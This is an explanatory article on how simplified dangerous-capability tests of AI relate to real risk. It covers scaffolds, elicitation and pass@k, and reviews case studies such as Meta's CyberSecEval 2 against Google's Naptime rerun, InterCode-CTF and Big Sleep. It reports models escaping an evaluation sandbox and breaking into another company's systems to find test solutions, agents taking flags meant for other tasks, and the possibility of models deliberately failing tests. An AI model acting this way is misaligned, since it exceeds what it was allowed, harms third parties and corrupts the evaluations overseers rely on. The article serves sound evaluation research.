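# Do simplified tests of dangerous AI capabilities stay valid as agents and elicitation improve?

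## What a simplified dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on new models, often before release, and so do government institutes and independent research groups. They can seldom test the harmful act itself, so they set simpler tasks that stand in for it and use the scores to estimate the danger. For example, a hacking puzzle can stand in for an attack on a power company, and writing a laboratory protocol can stand in for making an actual virus.

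Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that testers should measure how much closer a model moves a particular person or group to a specified harm, compared with the tools they already have. A score on a set of puzzles measures something much narrower, so testers need further reasoning to connect the two.

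### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

The large developers test their own models, and a few outside bodies also test them. The British government's AI Security Institute has built up a testing team since November 2023 and describes its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers don't mistake a refusal for an inability.

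Outsiders can see less of the American work than they used to. The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but kept it private, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

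METR, a nonprofit, is one of the independent groups. It is known for measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Outside testers often get limited access to a model, little information about it and not much time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count this as a threat to the rigour of the results in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word.

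Test scores help developers decide when to add safeguards, pause development or withhold a model. Most large developers have published frameworks that tie capability levels to such actions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, lists them side by side. OpenAI's framework requires security controls and safeguards for a model at the High level, and a halt to further development at the Critical level until stricter safeguards are in place. Meta's policy is to withhold a model that reaches its own High level. xAI sets its thresholds on scores from public benchmarks, so the test result nearly determines the decision. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because a new model had triggered an early warning, or because they could not rule out that more testing would show it had crossed a threshold.

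### A score belongs to the whole set-up

The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. It needs tools, such as a command line, a browser or a debugger, to run programs or open web pages. The scaffold is the program around the model that lets it act in steps, use tools and keep track of its work. The model, scaffold and tools together make up an agent. The token budget is the total amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words).

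A test score is therefore a function of at least five things:

S(model, scaffold, tools, budget, task set)

Anyone can change four of these five without changing the model, and the score may change as a result. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines a success probability for one task and one fixed agent configuration. A different agent may do better or worse on the same task. The budget is the easiest of the five to vary smoothly. Plotting success against budget gives a capability curve, and an ordinary score is one point on that curve.

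The scaffold alone can change a model's score. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on the same questions, with three attempts at each question. The questions were harmless general-assistance tasks that required web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a plain loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting, another split the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a full plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded. The gap was 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points.

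The plain loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so some of the 28 points may be due to the tools. That hardly matters to whether a single score describes the model, because the model stayed the same.

Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffolds, but the data contradicted this. Some coding results do support the prediction. In those collected by the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 stay between 73.2% and 77.6%. Perhaps scaffolds are starting to matter less for coding, where developers have put in the most work, but the Opus 4.7 result is a reason not to assume the same for other tasks.

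### The usual simplifications

Tests of dangerous capabilities tend to depart from real conditions in the same few ways.

- No tools: the model answers in text, where an attacker would give it a command line.
- One attempt: the first failure counts as the result.
- A short budget: the test cuts off an agent that may still be making progress.
- An isolated task: the agent faces one step of an attack, with the earlier steps already done for it.
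- A planted weakness: the task's author has put a flaw in the system, and the agent can take for granted that there is something to find.
- No defender: nobody reads the logs, locks the account or repairs the hole.
- Written answers in place of practical work: the model describes a laboratory procedure, and nobody carries it out.

These simplifications can bias the score in either direction. Taking away tools, retries and budget lowers it, while planted flaws, absent defenders and ready-made earlier steps raise it. Many tests do both at once. For example, a capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the solver finishes by finding a hidden string, the flag. For a model with no tools and one try, it is harder than real hacking in some respects and easier in others. It is impossible to tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

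Written answers are harder to interpret because they can overstate or understate a model's dangerous capabilities. A model may know the theory but be no help with laboratory work, or it may know more than a multiple-choice quiz can bring out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, predicts that relying on multiple-choice questions will distort risk assessments. It proposes future work to test this prediction for biological, chemical and hacking knowledge.

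Testers simplify mainly to save time. The AI Security Institute can run its lightest, automated tests in a few days and report on them within a week or two, while its deepest assessments, which include full expert probing and sometimes trials with human users, can take several weeks. Automated tests are also easier to repeat. A program can check for a flag without human judgement, and testers can give next year's model the same puzzle, whereas experts who probe a model by hand usually try each scenario once. The institute uses automated results to decide where closer testing is needed and warns against making strong claims from them alone.

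Tests are also simplified for safety, since nobody can responsibly test mass harm by attempting it. Even a contained test can go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models were looking for the solutions to their own test.

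### Two directions of error

An agent that succeeds at a simplified task has shown that it can do that task under the test's conditions. To conclude that it can also do the dangerous task, we have to assume that being able to do the first is sufficient for doing the second, and it usually isn't when the test has a planted flaw and no defender. Some successes are poor evidence even of ability at the simplified task. Testers who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score will overestimate the model, which is why the AI Security Institute keeps tuning tasks separate from scoring tasks. An agent that steals the answer key hasn't solved the puzzles, although the theft is evidence about its hacking ability.

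A failure is harder to read. It shows that this set-up did not produce P. To conclude that the model cannot do D, a tester needs two premises, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out both:

1. Elicitation was adequate. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of, through prompts, tools, agent design, computing budget or further training. If the testers did this well enough, failure at P means that the model cannot do P.
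2. The proxy is valid. Nothing can do D without being able to do P. If that holds, a model that cannot do P cannot do D.

The elicitation premise fails when testers get a lower score than the model could reach with plausible effort, which is called under-elicitation. The proxy premise fails when there is another route to the harm. For example, a model that cannot write an exploit for a server might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password, and a test of exploit writing would not detect this. Barnett and Thiergart add a condition that comes before either premise, that the testers thought of the relevant dangers.

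The best proxy for ruling a danger out is therefore different from the best one for ruling it in. If every route to the harm requires a certain easy step, failing that step is useful evidence that a model can't cause the harm, but passing it is almost no evidence that the model can. On a long, realistic task, success is useful evidence that the model can cause the harm, while failure is almost no evidence that it can't.

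A companion paper by the same two authors, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), draws the general conclusion that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. OpenAI accepts much of this, describing any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" in a passage of its framework reprinted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

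A low score is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability, and more thorough elicitation makes that evidence stronger. Suppose testers think there is a one-in-five chance that a model has some ability, and the model then fails their test. If their elicitation would miss a real ability half of the time, the chance drops only to about 11%. If it would miss one time in twenty, the chance drops to about 1%. But testers need the miss rate to make this calculation, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a principled method for finding it.

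They are less pessimistic about misuse by people than about AI systems that act on their own. For misuse, testers need only get more out of the model than an attacker could, and they may have advantages, such as a version without safety training or the chance to train the model further on the task. Those advantages shrink if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or the developer publishes them. A system acting on its own could use abilities that no human tester had brought out, or fail a test on purpose. A developer who relies on today's low scores to keep training bigger models must also assume that milder warning signs will appear early enough before the dangerous ability to be noticed.

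The premise about proxies raises an older question in testing, construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes checks that start with a clear definition of what is being measured. Assessors then ask whether the measurements fit that definition and what they must assume to rule out other explanations of the result. For example, in one biology study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. However, a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing the laboratory work. The written test may be a sound measure of protocol writing, but there is some doubt that it measures the ability to produce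 a virus.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can tell a working attempt from a failed one needs only a single success. For this reason testers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k independent attempts. If the agent solves a given task with probability p each time, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a p = 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in k = 20 attempts, because the chance of 20 failures is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In a one-attempt test, the same agent would fail 95% of the time and look close to useless.

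In practice p is unknown, so testers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The standard method, explained in *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), comes from the 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on Codex, a code-writing model. Testers make n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k of those attempts contains a success. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Substituting the observed rate c/n for p in the simpler formula gives a biased estimate, as simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm. With one success in 20 attempts and k = 10, the standard method gives 50% and the simpler formula about 40%.

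Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but often they are not. *UpSkill* (2026) notes that identical prompts with fixed settings can produce strongly correlated attempts, especially when the settings allow little randomness. An agent that repeats the same failed approach 20 times has effectively had fewer than 20 tries. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) develops one remedy, which is to replace k with a smaller effective number of attempts. If 20 correlated attempts are equivalent to 5 independent ones, the 64% falls to about 23%.

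A different mistake is to use a benchmark's average success rate as p. If an agent always solves 5 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 95, its average is 5%, and it will still have solved only 5% after 20 attempts at each task. Milletarì and Kundu give a less extreme example. Their agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Putting 35% into the formula gives an 88% chance of solving a task within five attempts. The correct figure is 75%, found by applying the formula to each group separately and weighting the results by each group's share of the tasks.

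Outside a test, one attempt can also affect the next. A defender who spots the first intrusion may fix the vulnerability before the second, and an agent that keeps notes on its failures may do better on later attempts.

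## CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime: an exploitation test rerun with tools

In April 2024 Meta tested whether language models could exploit flaws in small programs, and the models did badly. Two months later, researchers at Google gave some of the same models tools and let them reason at length, and one model went from almost zero to a perfect score on part of the test. The models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are long out of date, and we can't judge current systems by their scores. But the Google researchers changed the test conditions in stages and published a score for each, so we can see where much of the improvement came from.

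### Meta's test

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) includes an exploitation test, part of a larger set of security tests, to track how good models are getting at attacking software. Generators produce small programs of about 100 lines, most of them random, each with a planted flaw and a known solution. The model has to supply an input that triggers the flaw. Because the programs are new, a model can't have memorised the answers from its training data.

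The test had four kinds of task. In one, the model had to find a string that satisfied a list of constraints, and in another it had to tamper with a database. The other two involved memory errors in C and C++ programs, and Google reran only these. In a buffer-overflow task, the program copies the user's input into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fits, so an input that is too long overwrites a neighbouring value. The model got half a point for changing that value at all and a full point for changing it to a number in a specified range. The "advanced memory corruption" tasks covered a wider variety of memory errors, and the model got one point for success and none otherwise.

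Meta gave the model the whole source file and asked for a single input that would work. The model had to answer in JSON, a strict data format, with one field for the answer and no accompanying reasoning. It couldn't run the program to see what its input did. Meta tested GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4 because GPT-4 didn't support JSON output.

Most models scored zero on the database tasks and the buffer overflows. The best score on buffer overflows was 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", but they expected scores to rise as models got better at coding. They also said in advance that if models could solve these tasks reliably, it would indicate a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities.

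### Google's rerun

Glazunov and Brand (2024) work at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for undiscovered security flaws in widely used software. They thought Meta's way of posing the tasks was unrealistically hard. Human researchers guess at an input, run the program, look at what happened and guess again, rather than reading the program and writing down a single input. Glazunov and Brand argued that a test that rules this out could cause people to miss a breakthrough in what models can do.

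They proposed five principles for testing models on this kind of work:

- Let the model reason at length.
- Let it interact with the program, so that it can correct near misses.
- Give it the specialised tools that a human researcher would have.
- Check solutions automatically and with certainty. For example, either the program crashes or it doesn't.
- Let it make several separate attempts. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses within one attempt, but found this very inefficient.

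They built these principles into a scaffold called Naptime, which gives the model four tools. A code browser shows the source of any function and where else the program refers to it. A Python tool does calculations and builds precise inputs. A debugger runs the program on an input and lets the model inspect the program's state as it runs. A reporter lets the model either give up or declare success, which triggers an automatic check. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps.

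In one published log, GPT-4 crashed the program with its second input, which Meta's rules would not have allowed. It had read through the program and correctly identified the flaw, but its first input failed because it left out a number that the program expected before anything else. The debugger returned the error message, and the model added the number.

### Separating tools from repetition

Repetition alone raises pass@k, so a comparison between one old attempt and 20 new ones would prove little about tools. Glazunov and Brand therefore ran Meta's original prompt once, to check that they could reproduce its results, and then up to 20 times. They did the same with Naptime. These are the buffer-overflow scores:

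| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with 20 repeats of the old prompt and 0.71 with a single Naptime attempt. More repeats would not have closed the gap. Every solution the old prompt produced in these runs earned only half a point, so Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at around 0.50. To average 0.71 with Naptime, the model must have fully solved at least 42% of the tasks, even if it earned half a point on all the others.

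A Naptime attempt can run to 16 steps and so uses far more text than one short JSON answer, which is another reason to compare it with 20 attempts in the original format rather than one. Naptime still scores much higher in that comparison.

The rerun shows that Naptime's changes together made the difference, but not which change mattered most. Naptime added tools, reasoning and feedback from the program all at once, and there was no run in which the model could reason but had no tools.

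The old prompt also ranked the models incorrectly. With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo looked about as good as GPT-4 Turbo and far better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. With Naptime, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.99 and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 0.21. The GPT models' advantage under the old prompt seems to have been luck. A model earned half a point if the length of its input fell within a four-byte range, and the GPT models hit that range more often because their answers varied more. Over 20 attempts, the old test was therefore partly measuring how varied a model's guesses were. That is a worse failure of construct validity than scores that are uniformly too low.

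GPT-3.5 Turbo barely gained from Naptime. To use it, a model has to request source code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result without a serious mistake, and smaller models struggled to do this reliably. Adding a fixed allowance for missing tools would not have corrected Meta's scores, because the allowance needed at 20 attempts was about 0.02 for one model and 0.97 for another.

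### Memory corruption: a messier result

On advanced memory corruption, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but the two scores come from different models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 after 20 Naptime attempts, up from 0.16 in Meta's paper.

Some of the rise came from a change in how the test detected errors. Glazunov and Brand compiled the test programs with AddressSanitizer, a standard tool that stops a program when it detects a memory error. Without it, a memory error might not cause a visible crash. This change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt with Meta's prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32, even though the model had not got better at the task.

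There was also a problem with the tasks themselves. Many of the generated programs contained a function that halted the program whenever it met an unexpected character. A model could therefore crash the program with junk input and get full marks without finding the planted flaw. Glazunov and Brand noticed this when they reviewed the results, removed the check and ran everything again. The table gives both sets of scores, all with AddressSanitizer:

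| Model and tasks | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original tasks | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected tasks | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original tasks | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected tasks | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The correction cut GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55 and barely changed Gemini 1.5 Pro's, which became the highest. The original 0.76 was therefore too high as a measure of exploitation, whereas Meta's figures had been too low. Inflated scores like this may become more common as agents improve, since an agent that can explore a program is also better able to find a shortcut that the task's author overlooked.

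Another difference here is that Naptime's advantage appeared only across 20 attempts. On a single attempt, it hardly helped GPT-4 Turbo and made Gemini 1.5 Pro slightly worse. By 20 attempts, results with Meta's prompt had stopped improving, presumably because the model kept giving similar answers, while an agent that investigates the program can follow a different lead each time. A tester who tried Naptime once per task would have concluded that tools made little difference on the memory corruption tests.

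The Naptime scores could also be raised further. When Glazunov and Brand doubled the limit to 32 steps, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score over 20 attempts on the original tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.76. With 40 attempts and the usual 16-step limit, it reached 0.68. They had not searched thoroughly for the best settings, because a high score on this benchmark wasn't their main goal.

### One sentence in the prompt

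Meta's prompt for the buffer-overflow tasks never mentioned that the model had to exploit a memory error. Glazunov and Brand left this out of their own prompt too, to keep the comparison fair, but they saw in the logs that the omission was hurting the smaller models' performance. When they added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to make the program output a score of 1.0, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72 over 20 attempts.

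The added sentence gives away part of the puzzle, which is a problem if the test is supposed to measure whether a model can work out for itself what kind of problem it faces. But it matters little if the question is whether the model could help an attacker, because an attacker would tell the model what they wanted. For that purpose 0.72 is the better estimate, and the 0.26 reflects under-elicitation that one added sentence fixed.

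### What the puzzles left out

Glazunov and Brand thought these tools still needed substantial progress before they would make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work, and they did not claim that their scores showed a dangerous model. Each puzzle has a planted flaw, which the solver always reaches by giving the program an input. Much of real security research consists of finding the right place to look in a large system and understanding which parts of it an attacker could control, and the puzzles don't test either skill.

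So Project Zero broadly agreed with Meta about the practical danger in 2024, even though its rerun had overturned Meta's evidence. Meta's conclusion may well have been correct, but the score of 0.05 did not support it. Meta had also said that reliable solutions would indicate a breakthrough, but the score of 1.00 did not indicate one.

Meta published its next round of tests in July 2024. The paper, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), cites the Naptime result and lists "toy" programs and the lack of tools among the limitations of its exploitation test. Meta still ran the test without tools. The paper reports that Meta's Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23%, and judges that language models still gave no "dramatic uplift". I wouldn't put much weight on that ranking, because Naptime had reordered the models a month earlier.

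### Big Sleep

Naptime soon became Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind that looks for flaws in real software. In October 2024, Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the developers fixed it the same day (Google Project Zero, 2024). The same model had scored 0.02 on buffer overflows across 20 attempts with Meta's prompt.

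The team was also cautious about this, and thought a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software many generated inputs to find ones that make it crash.

Such finds have since become routine. In July 2025, Google Cloud reported that Big Sleep and Google's threat intelligence had identified another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were about to use. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Big Sleep and a second tool, CodeMender, check changes to Chrome every day, and in May 2026 these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

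*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) directly compares Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, by counting the vulnerabilities each found in Chrome's engine between April and September 2026. Big Sleep found 45 and Fuzzilli 37. Fuzzilli produced more vulnerability reports, 178 against 95, but many were duplicates or led to no fix. The bugs the two tools found overlapped by between 25% and 60%, depending on how Groß measured it.

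Big Sleep's task was harder than Meta's puzzles because there was no guarantee of a bug to find, but Google narrowed the search by pointing it at recent code changes in both SQLite and Chrome's engine.

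## InterCode-CTF: a beginner hacking benchmark rerun with a better agent

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks at roughly high-school level. Four teams published scores on it between 2023 and the end of 2024, ranging from just under 30% to 95%. The lowest came from Google DeepMind, which was testing its own models for dangerous capabilities. The highest came from Palisade Research, an AI safety group, which used well-known prompting methods and some extra software.

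*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) took its hacking tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for students. Each task consists of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. The agent types a command into a Linux command line, reads the output and chooses its next command. The first version of the benchmark therefore already let the model run commands and correct its mistakes, which Meta's exploitation test had not allowed before Project Naptime.

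Few of the benchmark's tasks resemble breaking into a system. Of the 100 tasks, 33 test general computer skills, 27 require working out what a program does, 19 are about cryptography and 15 require finding data hidden in files. Only six involve attacking a program or a website.

### The jump from 29% to 95%

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. It struggled with tasks that needed several steps of investigation (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*). Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2024. That September, Abramovich and colleagues reported 72 of 100 for EnIGMA, an agent with interactive tools for jobs such as debugging. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 81 of 85 for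 Palisade's agent.

Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade compare their 95% score with DeepMind's 29%, but the two tests used different models. DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, while Palisade's best agent combined two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Palisade didn't run Gemini 1.0 with its agent, so these results don't show how much DeepMind underestimated that model.

The evaluations also used different sets of tasks. Palisade dropped 15 of the 100: 12 needed internet resources that were unavailable, two required the model to look at images, and one had an answer that no longer matched the website it came from. DeepMind left out those 15 and some others. EnIGMA's score counts all 100 tasks. If none of the 72 tasks it solved were among the 15 that Palisade dropped, EnIGMA solved 85% of Palisade's set, and the gap between it and Palisade's agent is 10 percentage points instead of 23.

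### What Palisade changed

Palisade started from the benchmark's original agent, which had 10 turns per task. At each turn it saw only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each output. Turtayev and colleagues read the logs to see where it went wrong, and made these changes:

- Full history: the agent saw all its earlier commands and up to 3,500 characters of each output.
- More turns: agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. Palisade raised the limit to 12, and to 30 in the final agent.
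- Preinstalled tools: Palisade installed programs that the models had tried to use, and ran everything on Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing.
- Structured output: this OpenAI feature holds the model's answers to a fixed format, which made its commands and flags more likely to be valid.
- Written reasoning: the model wrote down a thought before each command, a method called ReAct.
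- A planning step: o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, wrote a plan before turn 12.
- Repeated attempts: the final agent had five attempts at each task, each from a clean start, and one success was enough.

Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade describe their general approach as simple and well known. They banned interactive programs such as text editors, although interactive tools were EnIGMA's main innovation. A more elaborate agent that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better than the one described above.

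The benefit of written reasoning was less obvious beforehand. When Yang and colleagues tried ReAct with GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary programming tasks, success rose from 47.3% to 58.7% on database queries but fell from 46.5% to 20.5% on Linux commands. The comparison was somewhat unfair to ReAct, because the simpler method kept going until the answer was right or the turns ran out, whereas the ReAct agent had to decide when it was done. Still, a tester who read these results might reasonably have left written reasoning out.

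### The same model with different agents

Palisade also ran GPT-4o with the original agent, so the model can be held fixed:

| Agent, with GPT-4o throughout | Attempts per task | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, 10 turns | 1 | 26 |
| Original agent, 10 turns | 10 | 43 |
| First ReAct agent, 10 turns | not stated | 83% |
| ReAct agent with planning, 30 turns | 5 | 79 |

Turtayev and colleagues don't say how many attempts their agent was allowed in reaching 83%, so the gain from the agent alone is uncertain. If it was allowed one, the right comparison is with the original agent's 26 tasks (about 30%), and the gain is more than 50 points. If it was allowed as many as 10, the right comparison is with the original agent's 43 tasks, and the gain is about 33 points.

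The last row avoids this problem because GPT-4o wrote the plans as well as the commands. In that run, the newer agent solved 79 tasks with five attempts at each, compared with 43 tasks with ten attempts at each for the original agent. Better elicitation therefore added at least 36 solved tasks out of 85 without any change to the model. The newer agent had longer attempts, with up to 150 turns per task in total against 100, but cutting them to 10 turns each made little difference, as the next set of results shows.

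The models also ranked differently with the original agent, and that ranking may have been wrong. In a single attempt with that agent, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks and the newer GPT-4o solved only 26.

Palisade improved its agent on the same tasks it used for scoring, partly by watching which tools the models tried to use, so its final scores are probably a little too high.

Other papers also find that the agent matters a great deal here. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that another agent, CTFAgent, beat the original agent in every task category. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a review of hacking competitions, finds that on every benchmark it examined, adding an agent scaffold made more difference than moving to the next model generation.

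Further training can also raise the score. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, kept the scaffold the same and trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 486 records of successful puzzle-solving. Its single-attempt score on 91 InterCode-CTF tasks rose from 65.9% to 83.5%. Anyone who can download a model can train it this way, so a test of the original may understate what an attacker could get from it.

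### Which changes mattered

Turtayev and colleagues then took their best agent and altered one thing at a time, which is called an ablation study:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra tools | 78 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
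| No structured output | 73 |
| Smaller model (GPT-4o-mini) for thoughts and commands | 71 |

Apart from switching the model, removing structured output lowered the score most. A model that works out the right command but writes it in the wrong format fails the task, and the score doesn't distinguish this from not knowing the command. Planning added about three solved tasks. Differences that small could be chance, since Palisade had found that an agent could solve a task once and fail it the next time with identical settings.

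Limiting the agent to 10 turns may have removed its planning step as well as the later turns, because the agent made its plan just before turn 12.

Each removal on its own reduced the number of solved tasks by two to eight, far less than the 36 or more gained over the original agent. With five attempts, an agent can often make up for a missing part. For example, if a tool isn't installed, the model may write a short program to do the same job. Turtayev and colleagues never removed written reasoning, the full history or the repeated attempts. They call ReAct their most significant improvement, which may be right, but the ablation can't confirm it because every version of the agent used ReAct.

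GPT-4o-mini solved 71 tasks with o1-preview still doing the planning, which is perhaps the most worrying result for testers. With the original agent, o1-preview by itself had solved 49 in one attempt. Some of the difference is due to GPT-4o-mini's extra attempts. But a tester who ranked models by their scores with the original agent could have dismissed a small, cheap model that could solve most of the benchmark.

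### Had the models seen the answers?

picoCTF puzzles are public, and so are many written solutions to them, so a model might have met the answers in training. Palisade became suspicious when an agent using GPT-3.5 Turbo, after getting stuck, sometimes produced flags that belonged to other tasks. In one case an agent working on task 16 went to the web address from task 54, which it had not been given, and found that task's flag.

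To check, Turtayev and colleagues asked the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got 9 right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, and the other two took longer. Palisade took the seven quick answers as a sign that those tasks were simply easy. Two of the seven are the same puzzle, which appears twice in the benchmark.

This left the question open, because the agent could have produced a correct flag either from memory or by solving a puzzle that was easy enough to solve anyway. The test also looked only for remembered flags, so it could not detect a model that had forgotten the flag but remembered the method from a published solution. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, and suggested that this might explain why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini models.

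However, memory is a poor explanation for the gain from better agents. GPT-4o had the same training with every agent, and it solved 26 tasks in one attempt with the original one. A better agent might help a model use a method it partly remembers, but an attacker would benefit from that too.

Milner and colleagues later studied the question by running six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on InterCode-CTF and three other benchmarks. Two AI judges then read the records of the agents' work to trace where each flag came from. On InterCode-CTF, the typical model recovered the flag in 79% of runs, but the judges classed only 64% of those recoveries as genuine solutions. Across all four benchmarks, 151 flags had been left where the agent could read them without an attack, while only 17 came from memory or from looking up a solution.

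Some answers still clearly came from memory. In one InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was meant to examine, wrote that the puzzle was well known, and gave the correct flag. The judges would not have caught a model that remembered the method and then carried it out, because that looks the same as solving the puzzle. They may also have been too strict with the easiest tasks, since Milner and colleagues acknowledge that a real solution to these can look like a shortcut.

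These models recovered fewer flags than Palisade's agent did in 2024, even though they are much more capable. The likely explanation is again the set-up. The models had about one attempt per task, with a $3 limit on each, and at least one task depended on a website the agent couldn't reach.

### What DeepMind concluded and what it changed

According to Turtayev and colleagues, DeepMind's 2024 report interpreted the low score as a sign that its models had little ability to exploit computer systems. DeepMind also reported a symptom of under-elicitation: agents could often produce the correct next action but didn't rank it first.

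Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) later explained how DeepMind used such scores. It treats poor results on InterCode-CTF and two harder sets of puzzles as ruling out the ability to fully automate cyberattacks. This is sensible, since a system that could carry out a whole attack on a company should be able to solve school puzzles, but the inference also requires good elicitation. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o's score of 26 out of 85 with the original agent would have been reassuring, although the model could solve 79 with a better one.

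By 2025 the benchmark could no longer provide reassurance about models' hacking abilities and had little other use. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of the 76 tasks DeepMind used, and DeepMind's report calls the benchmark largely saturated. *Capture the Flags* (2026) also found that several InterCode-CTF tasks no longer distinguish between models. But high scores didn't carry over to harder puzzles. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 86.8% of InterCode-CTF but only 18.2% of a university-level set.

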